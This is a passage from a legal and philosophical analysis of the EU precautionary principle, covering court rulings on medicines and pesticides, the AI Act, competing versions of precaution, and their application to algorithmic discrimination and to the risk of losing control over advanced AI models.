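In November 2002 the same court extended the principle much further in *Artegodan* (available in English on BAILII). The Commission had ordered the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants because medical experts now held that anti-obesity drugs should work in the long term. The manufacturers won because the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal. The judges added that it would have lost anyway, because the experts had exactly the same data as in 1996, when the Commission had allowed the drugs to stay on sale. The Court of First Instance explained in its press release that a change of consensus without new data does not justify withdrawing a medicine.

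The judges called precaution a general principle of Community law and held that it applies in all the Community's fields of activity. It requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment, and to put these interests before economic ones. The judges also made precautionary action mandatory rather than optional, at least for medicines. If new data raise serious doubts about a drug's safety or efficacy, and the balance of benefits and risks becomes unfavourable, the authority must suspend or withdraw it. The authority must still support its doubts with solid and convincing evidence, though this evidence need not settle the scientific question.

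*Artegodan* is a slightly weak authority for so broad a statement, because the judges had already decided the case on whether the Commission had the power to act. The Court of Justice upheld the result on that ground alone in 2003. But EU judges have repeated the definition many times since, so the weakness now matters less.

Later disputes over pesticides clarified how complete a risk assessment must be. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides that can harm bees, and Bayer, which made two of them, sued. On 6 May 2021 the Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal (C-499/18 P). It held that an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be required where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle by definition deals with scientific uncertainty. The chemical company BASF had more success in 2018 with a similar case about another insecticide, fipronil. The General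 Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) annulled most of the restrictions because the Commission had not first assessed their consequences. The five standards can therefore decide a case even when there is respectable evidence of a hazard.

*Blaise* (C-616/17) concerned whether the precautionary principle also binds the EU legislature. Activists in the south of France had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller in shops. When prosecutors charged them, the activists argued that the EU's pesticide regulation was too weak to satisfy the principle. The French court referred the question to the Court of Justice. According to the article *Fact or fiction*, the Court first determined what the principle requires of the legislature and then whether the regulation met that requirement.

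In October 2019, the Court held that legislators must respect the principle when they write rules of this kind, and must give the authorities a framework for obtaining enough information to assess the risks. The activists objected that companies supply the safety studies for their own products. The Court held that this did not invalidate the regulation, because the authorities must also consider independent research and must reject an application if the evidence is inadequate. It upheld the regulation after reviewing the legislators' choices only for manifest error. Critics can therefore cite *Blaise* against a law they consider too lax, but it does not give them a very strong argument.

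Most of the early cases came from companies that thought the EU had been too cautious, but more recent ones often come from environmental groups that want more caution. Sweden won a case of this second kind in 2007, when the court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (2020) argues that EU judges have relied on a quantitative threshold of risk in challenges to regulatory acts, and that this approach is legally defensible but too narrow to capture what precaution is about.

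The campaigners did better in 2025. The EU normally approves the active substance in a pesticide for up to ten years and can then renew the approval for up to fifteen. If the reassessment runs late, the Commission can temporarily extend the old approval. On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled in three cases that the Commission may not grant these extensions automatically or systematically, as reported in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025). PAN Europe, which brought one of the cases, over the fungicide dimoxystrobin, says in *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission* that the extension was six years and that the judges reaffirmed the Commission's duty to respect the precautionary principle. The ruling makes it harder for the Commission to keep a product on the market indefinitely under an old assessment.

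On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the Commission's 2021 reapproval of the insecticide cypermethrin (C-316/24 P). According to the environmental law group ClientEarth, the European Food Safety Authority had identified high risks to aquatic life, honeybees and other arthropods outside the treated fields. The Commission relied on measures to reduce these risks. The General Court accepted this in 2024, but the Court of Justice did not. PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026) interprets the rulings to mean that the Commission can set aside such warnings only if solid evidence shows that the protective measures will work. This is the winning side's interpretation, and it concerns a statute with detailed safety criteria, but it fits *Pfizer*, where the judges also required scientific reasons for departing from expert advice.

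### Which harms the principle covers

None of these cases is about computers. The treaty mentions precaution only for the environment. The Communication adds human, animal and plant health. *Artegodan* adds safety, including consumer safety, and the official summary also mentions consumer policy. The texts do not extend the principle to discrimination, privacy or unfair treatment by a public office.

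On scope alone, the EU precautionary principle therefore fits a hypothetical AI catastrophe better than the Dutch benefits scandal, even though the evidence for the scandal is far better. An irreversible loss of control over AI that killed large numbers of people would plainly damage public health and safety, so it falls within the principle's scope. Whether the evidence for it passes the *Pfizer* test is a separate question. The injuries in the Dutch scandal were mainly discrimination and financial loss. Some parents' health surely suffered as well, but it would be strained to treat the scoring model as a health hazard for that reason.

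A lawyer could try to close this gap by arguing that if regulators may act early against a food additive that might be harmful, they should also be able to act early against a fraud-detection model that might discriminate, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people against discrimination. This argument is reasonable, but accepting it would extend the case law. It may also be unnecessary, since discrimination by a public authority is already illegal.

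### The AI Act does not name the principle

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not mention the precautionary principle in its 113 articles or in the 180 recitals that introduce and explain them, although people often describe the Act as the principle applied to AI. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because EU legislators named the principle in the 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms, the main chemicals regulation (REACH, 2006), and the 2009 pesticide regulation that the activists challenged in *Blaise*.

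The Act rests on Articles 114 and 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, neither of which mentions precaution. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can circulate in the single market. Article 16 concerns personal data, and the legislators needed it for the rules on certain police uses of AI, such as facial recognition in public places.

REACH also rests on the single-market article, so the choice of treaty articles does not settle the matter by itself. The single-market article requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers, and to consider new scientific developments. Legislators can build precaution into a single-market law, and they said they were doing so in REACH but not in the AI Act.

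Much of the Act is ordinary product-safety law. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The Act also bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, because legislators considered them incompatible with the EU's values, not because of scientific uncertainty about their harms.

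The rules for the most capable general-purpose models are the best evidence for the common claim. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The developer then has to assess and reduce such risks, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The recitals mention problems of human control among the risks to consider. If an evaluation by the Commission raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can ask the developer for protective measures. This standard is close to *Pfizer* in spirit because it requires support for the concern but not proof.

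Parts of the Act are therefore precautionary, but the Act does not simply apply the principle. The difference could matter in court. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer who had planted genetically modified maize despite a national ban. Italy had defended the ban as a precaution, but the EU regulation allowed emergency measures only where a serious risk was evident. The Court held that the general principle could not relax this condition (C-111/16). By the same reasoning, the Commission could not use precaution to demand protective measures from an AI developer on weaker grounds than the Act allows. If the Act's wording is unclear and health or safety is at stake, judges could still use the general principle to interpret it.

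Campaigners would also find it harder to enforce precaution for AI than for pesticides. In the dimoxystrobin case, PAN Europe first used an EU regulation to ask the Commission to review its decision, then sued when the Commission refused (General Court, 2026). That regulation covers breaches of environmental law, so a group that thought the Commission too lenient with an AI model would usually need another way to bring a case.

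## Versions of the principle and what each demands

The EU's legal test binds the EU institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law, but not ethics councils or technology assessment offices. So a council that recommends "precaution" could mean any of the versions that diplomats, campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have written.

### The common form

Most versions have the same structure. The environmental economist Alan Randall describes it with three variables, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. When the evidence for a threat exceeds some level E, and the threat is worse than some level T, the authorities should use a remedy stronger than R. One regulator might set E at a single good animal study, T at permanent organ damage and R at a warning label. A stricter regulator could keep the same E and T but ban the product.

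Randall thinks the three settings should depend on one another. Some remedies also produce information. If a regulator allows a new pesticide in only one district and monitors the bees there, it limits any damage and learns whether the pesticide harms bees. The more the authorities are likely to learn from a remedy, the less evidence they should need before using it, and the smaller the threat that can justify it.

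In 1999 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin compared existing formulations of the principle using four dimensions, which he called threat, uncertainty, action and command. He summarized the formulations as a rule that if there is a threat, and it is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. Command is the force of the rule, which can permit, advise or oblige an authority to act. A version is stricter if it covers smaller harms, applies on weaker evidence, prescribes harsher measures or leaves the authority less choice.

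Versions of the principle cannot always be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, because they can differ on several of Sandin's dimensions at once. For example, a version that orders a total ban but applies only to the end of civilisation is neither stronger nor weaker overall than one that recommends a warning label for any suspected skin irritant. The OECD does treat precaution as a "continuous variable", but *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, rejects any such scale. It uses the practices of navigators as examples and argues that nobody can rank these practices by strength or reduce them to one rule. "Weak" and "strong" are still useful for comparing versions with similar triggers.

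### Rio and Wingspread

The most quoted version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

Under Principle 15, a government can still do nothing because a measure costs too much or would not work, or because another problem is more urgent. States also have to apply the precautionary approach only as far as their capabilities allow.

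In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and wrote a stricter version of the principle. Under the Wingspread Statement, authorities should take precautionary measures against any threat of harm to human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective.

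Wingspread also has rules on procedure. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The process must be open and democratic and include the people who might be harmed. Decision-makers must consider the full range of alternatives, including not going ahead.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the burden of proof requires a product's proponent to show safety up to some threshold, where previously an opponent had to show harm up to some threshold. Critics often take it to require absolute certainty that a product is harmless, which no company can prove, but the encyclopedia describes this reading as a misunderstanding. The Wingspread Statement does not set the threshold, so it could require anything from a routine test to a practical impossibility. Requiring companies to show safety also makes them research the dangers of their products,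 which they have a reason to avoid if they may sell anything until someone proves it dangerous.

### Stewart's four versions

The American lawyer Richard Stewart sorted the versions by what they require of a regulator.

1. **Non-preclusion:** scientific uncertainty should not automatically prevent the regulation of an activity that might cause significant harm.
2. **Margin of safety:** regulators should limit an activity to a level below the one at which anyone has observed or predicted harm.
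3. **Best available technology:** anyone whose activity has an uncertain potential for significant harm must use the best available technology to reduce the risk, unless they show that there is no appreciable risk.
4. **Prohibition:** the authorities should forbid such an activity unless its proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk.

The non-preclusion version is close to the Rio Declaration, and the prohibition version is one way to read the Wingspread Statement. The best available technology version resembles the Vorsorge (precaution) duty in Germany's 1974 Immission Control Act, which required the smelter to install a modern filter.

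Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, rejects the versions that impose technology controls or bans. He holds that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution and that these rules would make society worse off. If a known hazard will kill ten people a year and the best estimate for a poorly understood one is also ten, these versions would have the regulator treat the second more strictly only because scientists know less about it. Stewart accepts two reasons for caution. People may reasonably dislike risks of very large harm more than the expected damage would suggest, and it may be worth waiting for information before allowing a risky activity.

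This argument works best when regulators have a usable estimate. If experts cannot say whether the number is zero or ten million, the regulator has no average to compare with the known hazard. But Stewart's point about information still applies and can justify a long delay if research is likely to narrow the range.

### Three jobs

The versions also have different uses. Some rule out an argument, some guide how much evidence is enough, and some are used to choose between options. An advisory body that does not specify which use it means can seem to recommend much more than it intends.

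The Rio Declaration mainly bars the argument that scientific uncertainty justifies delaying action. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) defends the principle against the complaint that it would forbid everything, since almost any activity might do harm. The paper proposes pairing the principle with either a stated level of evidence that triggers it or a *de minimis* rule, under which authorities ignore risks below some very low probability. A *de minimis* rule is easy to use for a chemical plant with known failure rates. It is much less useful for Case B, irreversible loss of human control over AI, because nobody has a sound probability to compare with the cut-off. For that case, an advisory body would need a trigger that describes the quality of the evidence.

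The second job concerns evidence. A regulator can raise a false alarm by restricting something harmless, or miss a warning by permitting something harmful. With the same data, it can usually make one mistake less often only by making the other more often. Researchers normally guard against false alarms, because a false finding misleads everyone who builds on it. Some philosophers argue that regulators should instead guard more against missed warnings, because these may lead to deaths.

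Toxicologists' safety factors already work this way. The usual factor is 100, so if rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is half a milligram per kilogram. The factor is an assumption that protects people until better data are available, and using it doesn't require believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats.

The philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm objected that giving extra weight to evidence of harm distorts our beliefs and eventually does more harm than good. The objection is sound if the extra weight changes what scientists believe, but much weaker if it only changes what officials assume when making a decision. The European Commission's 2000 Communication distinguished between these two cases.

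The third job is to choose between options, and even people who favour precaution disagree about which rule to use. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse the outcome is than the best that another choice would have achieved. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compared the two rules using the example of a dying lake. Officials can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. There are three scientific opinions: the iron will save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or it will die anyway. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the lake's death and −5 to the iron's side effects on animals that drink the water.

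| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Regret is the difference between an option's outcome and the best outcome officials could have achieved had they known which opinion was right. Under maximin they do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Under minimax regret they add the iron, because their regret would be at most 5 points, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule because precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost by choosing cautiously. Officials therefore cannot settle whether to treat the lake by appealing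 to precaution alone.

Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, argued in 2006 that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule because it conflicts with other reasonable conditions on choice. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* disputes three of Peterson's premises. One is, roughly, that a big enough improvement in the odds of ordinary outcomes can always make up for some small rise in the odds of a fatal one. Someone who refuses to trade ordinary benefits against mass death will not accept that premise, so Peterson has not proven that the principle is incoherent.

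### Gardiner's core principle

As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. Suppose one option pays 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another pays 15 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Maximin requires choosing the first because its worst result is one point higher. This holds even if good conditions are 99% likely, when the average payoffs are about 7 and 15.

Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that decision-makers should use maximin only in special circumstances, and called the result the Rawlsian core precautionary principle. The name refers to John Rawls, who had used similar conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue that people who did not know their future place in society would choose principles that protect the worst off. Gardiner's principle applies only if all of these conditions hold:

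1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, restates the three conditions from Rawls but leaves out the realism condition. Without that condition, a sufficiently frightening story could trigger the principle even if it were unrealistic. Gardiner argues that the conditions answer the charge that the principle is extreme and show what many disputes are about. People who disagree about climate policy may accept the principle but differ over whether the situation meets its conditions.

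The condition about gains has been the most disputed. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that it restricts the principle to trivial cases and stops it from applying to climate change, because cutting emissions costs so much. Gardiner replies that a large sum of money can still matter relatively little. A country might reasonably care little about getting its luxury goods two years later, however expensive they are, if accepting the delay would remove the risk of climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life.

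Gardiner's reply is convincing for luxuries, but it shows that the result depends heavily on how the options are described. For AI, a permanent ban would give up every benefit of more capable systems, while a two-year pause would only postpone them. Even the pause could be a serious loss if those benefits include treatments for people who will die in the meantime. Decision-makers would also have to believe that two years were enough to remove the danger, because otherwise the pause would not guarantee the minimum on which the condition depends.

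Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that Rawls's conditions apply to real policy. Rawls designed a thought experiment with two well-defined options and a single representative chooser who could not go back on the choice, whereas climate policy has many decision-makers. A government that cuts emissions may drive factories abroad, or lose an election to a party that reverses the policy. Nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like, so an ambitious climate policy is not a definite option with a guaranteed worst case. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that climate ethics must also weigh the risks of the remedies, which a precautionary principle had seemed to make unnecessary.

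The same problem arises in Case B. No European government can guarantee that developers elsewhere will stop, so its own ban might leave the worst outcome unchanged. This weakens the case for applying maximin to a national ban, though less so for an international agreement that the main developers would obey.

### Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle

Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, objects mainly that a strict version can forbid every choice, including inaction. But his *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends two narrower principles. The one for irreversible harm applies when regulators do not know how large or how likely the harm is. They should then spend money to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor buys an option. For AI, a government might fund independent testers and require a reliable way to shut a model down, although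 it may never need either.

The catastrophic-harm principle calls for special precautions against the worst case, and Sunstein develops it in steps. Its most modest form requires regulators to take the expected damage seriously even if the catastrophe is very unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance each year that 200 million people will die amounts to 200 expected deaths a year, which most governments would not ignore if the cause were a faulty car. Sunstein thinks they might ignore the catastrophic risk because people often fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and because politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help only in the distant future.

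Regulators should also count knock-on effects, since a disaster that wrecks hospitals, trade and public order causes harm beyond the initial deaths. They may then pay extra for safety, as people do when they buy insurance.

The most demanding step applies under uncertainty, when nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators should eliminate the worst case if it is much worse than the worst case under the alternative, and if eliminating it is not extraordinarily burdensome. Regulators need not act if the two worst cases are about equally bad and the precaution is extraordinarily burdensome.

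Sunstein's principle is easier to satisfy than Gardiner's, which requires that people care relatively little for what they give up. Sunstein allows them to care about it a good deal, as long as the burden is not extraordinary and the precaution avoids something much worse. But his principle is vague, because "much worse" and "extraordinarily burdensome" leave most of the decision to judgement.

Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* names artificial intelligence as a possible case of unknown probabilities, but warns against adopting maximin too quickly. Eliminating the worst case might impose high risks and costs, destroy large benefits or potential "miracles", or create new risks that are equally uncertain. A broad ban on AI could do all three, but these are much weaker objections to stricter testing before release.

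### The versions applied to Cases A and B

Case A is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the practical question is what a tax office should do if it wants a similar fraud-scoring model today. In Case B, a developer wants to build a general-purpose model more capable than any yet tested. Read literally, Rio covers only the environment and Wingspread only the environment and health, so discrimination by a tax office falls outside both. The table omits this limit because an ethics council could adopt the reasoning of either version without its original scope.

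| Version | Case A: a new fraud-scoring model | Case B: a more capable general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Triggered. The office may not cite missing proof as a reason to postpone cost-effective safeguards. | Triggered if the threat is credible. Governments may not cite missing proof as a reason to postpone cost-effective safeguards. |
| Wingspread Statement | Triggered. The office must show that the model is safe, consult parents and consider alternatives such as random checks. | Triggered. The developer must show that people will keep control of the model, and the public must have a say. |
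| Non-preclusion | Triggered. The state may regulate but does not have to. | Triggered. The state may regulate but does not have to. |
| Margin of safety | Triggered. The office keeps wrongful flags well below the rate known to do harm. | Triggered in principle, but nobody knows a safe level of capability from which to measure the margin. |
| Best available technology | Triggered. The office uses the best available bias tests, explanations and human review. | Triggered. The developer uses the best available safety tests, security and shutdown controls. |
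| Prohibition | Triggered. The office may not use the model until it has shown that there is no appreciable risk. | Triggered. The developer may not build the model until it has shown that there is no appreciable risk. |
| Gardiner's core principle | Not triggered. The office can measure the error rate, so probabilities are available. | Triggered only if the outcome is realistic and people care little for the gains they forgo. They then choose the option with the least bad worst case. |
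| Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle | Not triggered. The harm is grave but not catastrophic. | Triggered. Regulators eliminate the worst case unless the burden is extraordinary or the alternative is about as bad. |

Some entries for Case A use the word "precaution" loosely. In a 2004 essay on the word's everyday meaning, Sandin proposed that an action is a precaution only if the person intends it to prevent something bad, has good reasons for taking it, and does not believe that the harm is certain or highly probable without it. By this definition, a tax office that removes a nationality indicator because it knows the indicator discriminates is preventing a known harm rather than taking a precaution. Precaution applies more to the untested parts of a new model.

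The weak versions cover both cases but require very little. Under Rio or non-preclusion, an ethics council could tell a finance minister and an AI regulator that a lack of proof does not excuse inaction, and both could comply by commissioning a study. These versions have some value because officials do use uncertainty as an excuse, but they do not specify which measure to take.

The strong versions demand much more, and they affect the two cases very differently. If the tax office bears the burden of proof, it can run the model on old files, compare the results for Dutch and foreign parents, and count the errors, which might take months. The developer in Case B has no comparable test, because laboratory results may not carry over to real use. If the standard is "no appreciable risk", a rule that briefly delays the tax office could stop the developer indefinitely. Some people who worry about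 Case B would welcome that, but they would need to defend a ban openly, because agreeing on the burden of proof in Case A does not commit anyone to one.

The two principles for catastrophe do not help with Case A. An adviser who relied on them would need a separate reason to protect the families, such as anti-discrimination law.

Of the versions, requiring the best available technology comes closest to covering both cases while demanding something definite. Regulators can apply it without a probability or proof of harm, and lawyers already know how to write such rules for factories. Its weakness is that the best available safeguard may not be good enough. A smelter's filter removes a measurable share of the sulphur, but nobody can yet say how much the best shutdown control reduces the risk of losing control of a model. It may also be right to abandon a scoring model that singles out foreign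 parents, however good the available bias tests are.

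## Documented harms, and harms that accumulate

The second premise of the argument is that documented harms fall under precaution. The obvious objection is that they do not need it, because prevention already requires an authority to act when it knows that a system injures people, and the injured can go to court. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the data protection authority fined the minister for discrimination without any debate about scientific uncertainty, because its investigators had established how the model used nationality. Calling the fine "precautionary" would only suggest that the facts were in doubt, which would not help the victims.

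One way to tell a precautionary measure from a preventive one is to ask whether reassuring research could end it. The EU's provisional ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed, for example, would have lost its justification if scientists had shown that resistance could not spread from animals to people. Some rulings on AI do not depend on such research. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) describes a Finnish case about automated lending, in which a tribunal objected to judging one applicant's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. More accurate statistics would not answer that objection, so the ruling is not precautionary.

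The objection is largely right about harm that has already happened. It is weaker when an authority has to decide what to allow next.

### What stays uncertain about a known harm

An office that buys a fraud-scoring model today knows that such models can discriminate, but not whether this one does, because it may use different data on a different population. Removing the nationality indicator may not help if a family's postcode is a close proxy for nationality. A regulator could treat scoring models as a class and rely on evidence about similar ones, as with the feed antibiotics in *Alpharma*.

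Testing can remove much of this uncertainty, though less than people might expect. Suppose the office runs the model on 300 correct claims from a small minority, and the model wrongly flags none of them. A model that wrongly flags 1 in 100 such claims would still pass this test about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If 10,000 families from that minority made correct claims, that model would wrongly flag about 100 of them. But ordinary prevention can handle this risk, because the office can measure it and can test more files if the range of plausible error rates is too wide.

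General-purpose models are harder to test because their developers do not know where customers will use them. Under anti-discrimination law, whether a distinction is lawful depends on its purpose and on whether a less harmful alternative exists, and both vary with context. Orwat and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to design a model that will be lawful in every context. A fault in the model can also spread to the products that other companies build on it.

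The size of a known harm is often unclear too. People rejected by an automated system may never learn which criteria it used, or that it treated someone else better, so complaints will undercount the victims. Companies hold most of the information about what their systems do. Even in the Dutch case, after years of investigation, nobody has a reliable count of the families the algorithm harmed.

Long-term effects are the most uncertain. Some systems learn from data their own decisions produced. If a police force sends more patrols to the districts where a model predicts crime, officers will record more crime there, and the new data will seem to confirm the prediction, so a small bias can grow. Orwat and colleagues also describe chilling effects, in which people avoid digital services or stop expressing opinions in public because they do not know who is profiling them or how.

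These slow effects are a better reason for precaution than doubts about the next scoring model, because no test before release can show how a system will affect a society over ten years. An authority that wants to limit these effects has to act on incomplete evidence, monitor the results and change its rules as it learns.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Anti-discrimination and data protection law mostly help people who have noticed a violation and want redress. EU equality law makes redress easier, because once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none. But the claimant must first notice that something is wrong, which is hard if the system is opaque. Orwat and colleagues therefore see the difficulty of recognising harm afterwards as one of the main reasons for regulating beforehand.

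Maciej Kuziemski, a policy researcher writing in the Gulf Times, wants to use the precautionary principle to shift the burden onto the creators of algorithms. He offers it as an answer both to people who fear for humanity's survival and to those who worry about fairness and jobs, because he thinks neither group has convincing evidence. He cites a comparison of 19 studies whose forecasts of jobs lost to automation ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. His view of the evidence fits the debate about jobs but not the benefits scandal, where the evidence of discrimination was solid.

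A duty to show safety before sale can be justified without precaution. Cars must pass crash tests even though the dangers of crashes are well understood. Precaution becomes important when a test is inconclusive. Suppose a developer tests a hiring model and cannot tell whether it treats disabled applicants fairly, because the data include too few of them. The aim of preventing known harm does not determine who should bear the burden of the missing evidence. A precautionary rule can place that burden on the developer by requiring a person to decide on these applications until the developer has better data.

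EU law on AI applies the precautionary principle only in part. *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) compares the EU's digital laws with its rules on medicines. Drug companies run their own trials, but a public agency examines the evidence before the product goes on sale. Under the digital laws, companies mostly assess their own risks, and the authorities usually step in only after harm or a breach of the rules. The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance. It also lets a provider decide, within limits, that a system used in a high-risk area poses no significant risk and so does not count as high-risk.

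The legal scholar Raphael Gellert, whom Orwat and colleagues cite, describes the choice of category as one between false alarms, where regulators label some harmless systems high-risk, and missed warnings, where they leave some dangerous ones out. Gellert argues that the precautionary principle would extend regulation to systems outside the high-risk category. That would catch more dangerous systems but also burden many developers whose products harm nobody.

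### Rights and thresholds

A regulator can set a limit for a pesticide because toxicologists usually expect no one to fall ill below a certain intake. Violations of equality and privacy have no such threshold. Researchers can find out what makes a model discriminate, but not how much discrimination is acceptable. Orwat and colleagues argue that a regulator who accepted violations against a certain percentage of the population would deny those people equal moral worth. They also object to ranking violations on a scale from trivial to serious.

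The AI Act does not solve this problem. It treats threats to rights as risks, alongside threats to health and safety, but it sets no numerical limits for bias or intrusions on privacy, as Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. Standards bodies and regulators are supposed to work out acceptable levels over time.

More research would not necessarily help them, because people disagree about what equality requires. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims from one group contain errors, and 200 of 1,000 from another. A perfect model would flag exactly those claims, so it would flag the second group twice as often. To flag 150 claims from each group, it would have to flag at least 50 correct claims from the first and miss at least 50 faulty ones from the second. Equal accuracy and equal flagging rates both have sensible defenders, and the office cannot choose between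 them by collecting more data. Orwat and colleagues call this "normative ambiguity", meaning disagreement about which values and concepts should count in judging a risk. Precaution deals with missing facts, so it cannot settle this disagreement.

Vargas and De Gregorio conclude that EU digital law has moved away from precaution. They say lawmakers once relied on scientific evidence but now judge digital risks by their effect on fundamental rights and democracy, and that EU digital policy of the past decade does not formally invoke the principle. They contrast pollutants, which scientists can measure in micrograms, with algorithmic bias, which has no stable unit. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because nobody could calculate the probability of harm in *Pfizer* either, and the Commission's guidelines tell authorities to consider things that have no price. But Vargas and De Gregorio are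 right that the missing facts differ in kind, since a toxicologist at least knows what counts as liver damage.

Rights lawyers weigh rights against other aims, but they do not add up damage and benefit. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a state may restrict a right only if the restriction is provided for by law, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and proportionate, and leaves the essence of the right intact. A tax office, for example, would have to explain why random checks could not catch enough fraud, and could not simply set the money it saved against the number of families it had treated unfairly. Human dignity cannot be weighed against other aims at all.

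Teichmann interprets the AI Act's bans as precaution in practice, and its duties for high-risk systems as a proportionate way to reduce risk. The first claim is doubtful because the bans rest on the EU's values. For example, a study showing that social scores were accurate would not remove the objection to social scoring.

The best way to combine rights and precaution is to have rights law determine which outcomes are unacceptable and precaution determine how much evidence an authority needs before it acts to prevent them. *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, an article on AI in human genomics, similarly describes the precautionary principle as a general guide for policy under uncertainty, not a definitive decision-making tool. *The Autonomous Mind* addresses the threat to freedom of thought from technology that could decode or manipulate mental processes. It uses the principle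 to justify considering the consequences early, which doesn't require putting a price on freedom of thought.

The same difficulty arises if no system can avoid violations entirely. The Commission's guidelines say that precaution must not aim at zero risk, while Orwat and colleagues hold that in some uses of AI no remaining violation is acceptable. They mention systems that estimate whether someone will reoffend, where an error could help send an innocent person to prison. An ethics council that agrees with them should ask for a ban on grounds of dignity. If it recommends precaution instead, a government could reasonably respond by making the errors rarer.

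### Nemitz's case for precaution

Paul Nemitz, a lawyer and senior adviser in the European Commission's justice department, has made the strongest case for applying the precautionary principle to AI even where its harms are already known. Writing in a personal capacity in *Profiling the European Citizen* (Nemitz, 2018), he starts from the work of Hans Jonas and reads the principle as covering any technology that has unforeseeable long-term effects and might substantially damage humanity's existence.

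Nemitz compares AI with nuclear power. The public could not see radiation, and opinion turned against reactors only after several disasters. He thinks societies should not learn about AI through disasters, because the damage could destroy their means of correcting it. After a reactor accident, a parliament can still close the other reactors. But if a government or company could watch and profile everyone, opponents might be unable to organise, and nobody could then reverse the mistake. Nemitz therefore wants compulsory impact assessments and laws that the authorities can enforce against companies, including duties to build respect for democracy and rights into the technology.

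This is a good answer to the claim that existing law is enough, because liability and anti-discrimination law depend on independent courts and governments that voters can remove. A technology that weakened those institutions would also weaken the remedies for its other harms. *Pfizer* supports giving extra weight to such damage, since the judges allowed authorities to consider whether harm would be irreversible.

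The argument has two weak points. Nemitz says the risks of AI are "already largely identified", which sounds like a case for prevention, but his own test for precaution requires effects that nobody can foresee. He could reply that we know the kinds of harm but not their eventual extent. His main example is harder to defend, because he asserts that digital manipulation stole the Brexit referendum but offers no evidence that it changed the result.

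Nemitz later developed the argument with the journalist Matthias Pfeffer. In 2020, they wrote that people already live under the power of companies that control technology, and may one day live under the power of technology itself. They considered both problems urgent. Their version of precaution calls for hard decisions today to make it almost certain that serious long-term harm will not occur. This is much stricter than the Commission's version, which allows a government to decide to do nothing.

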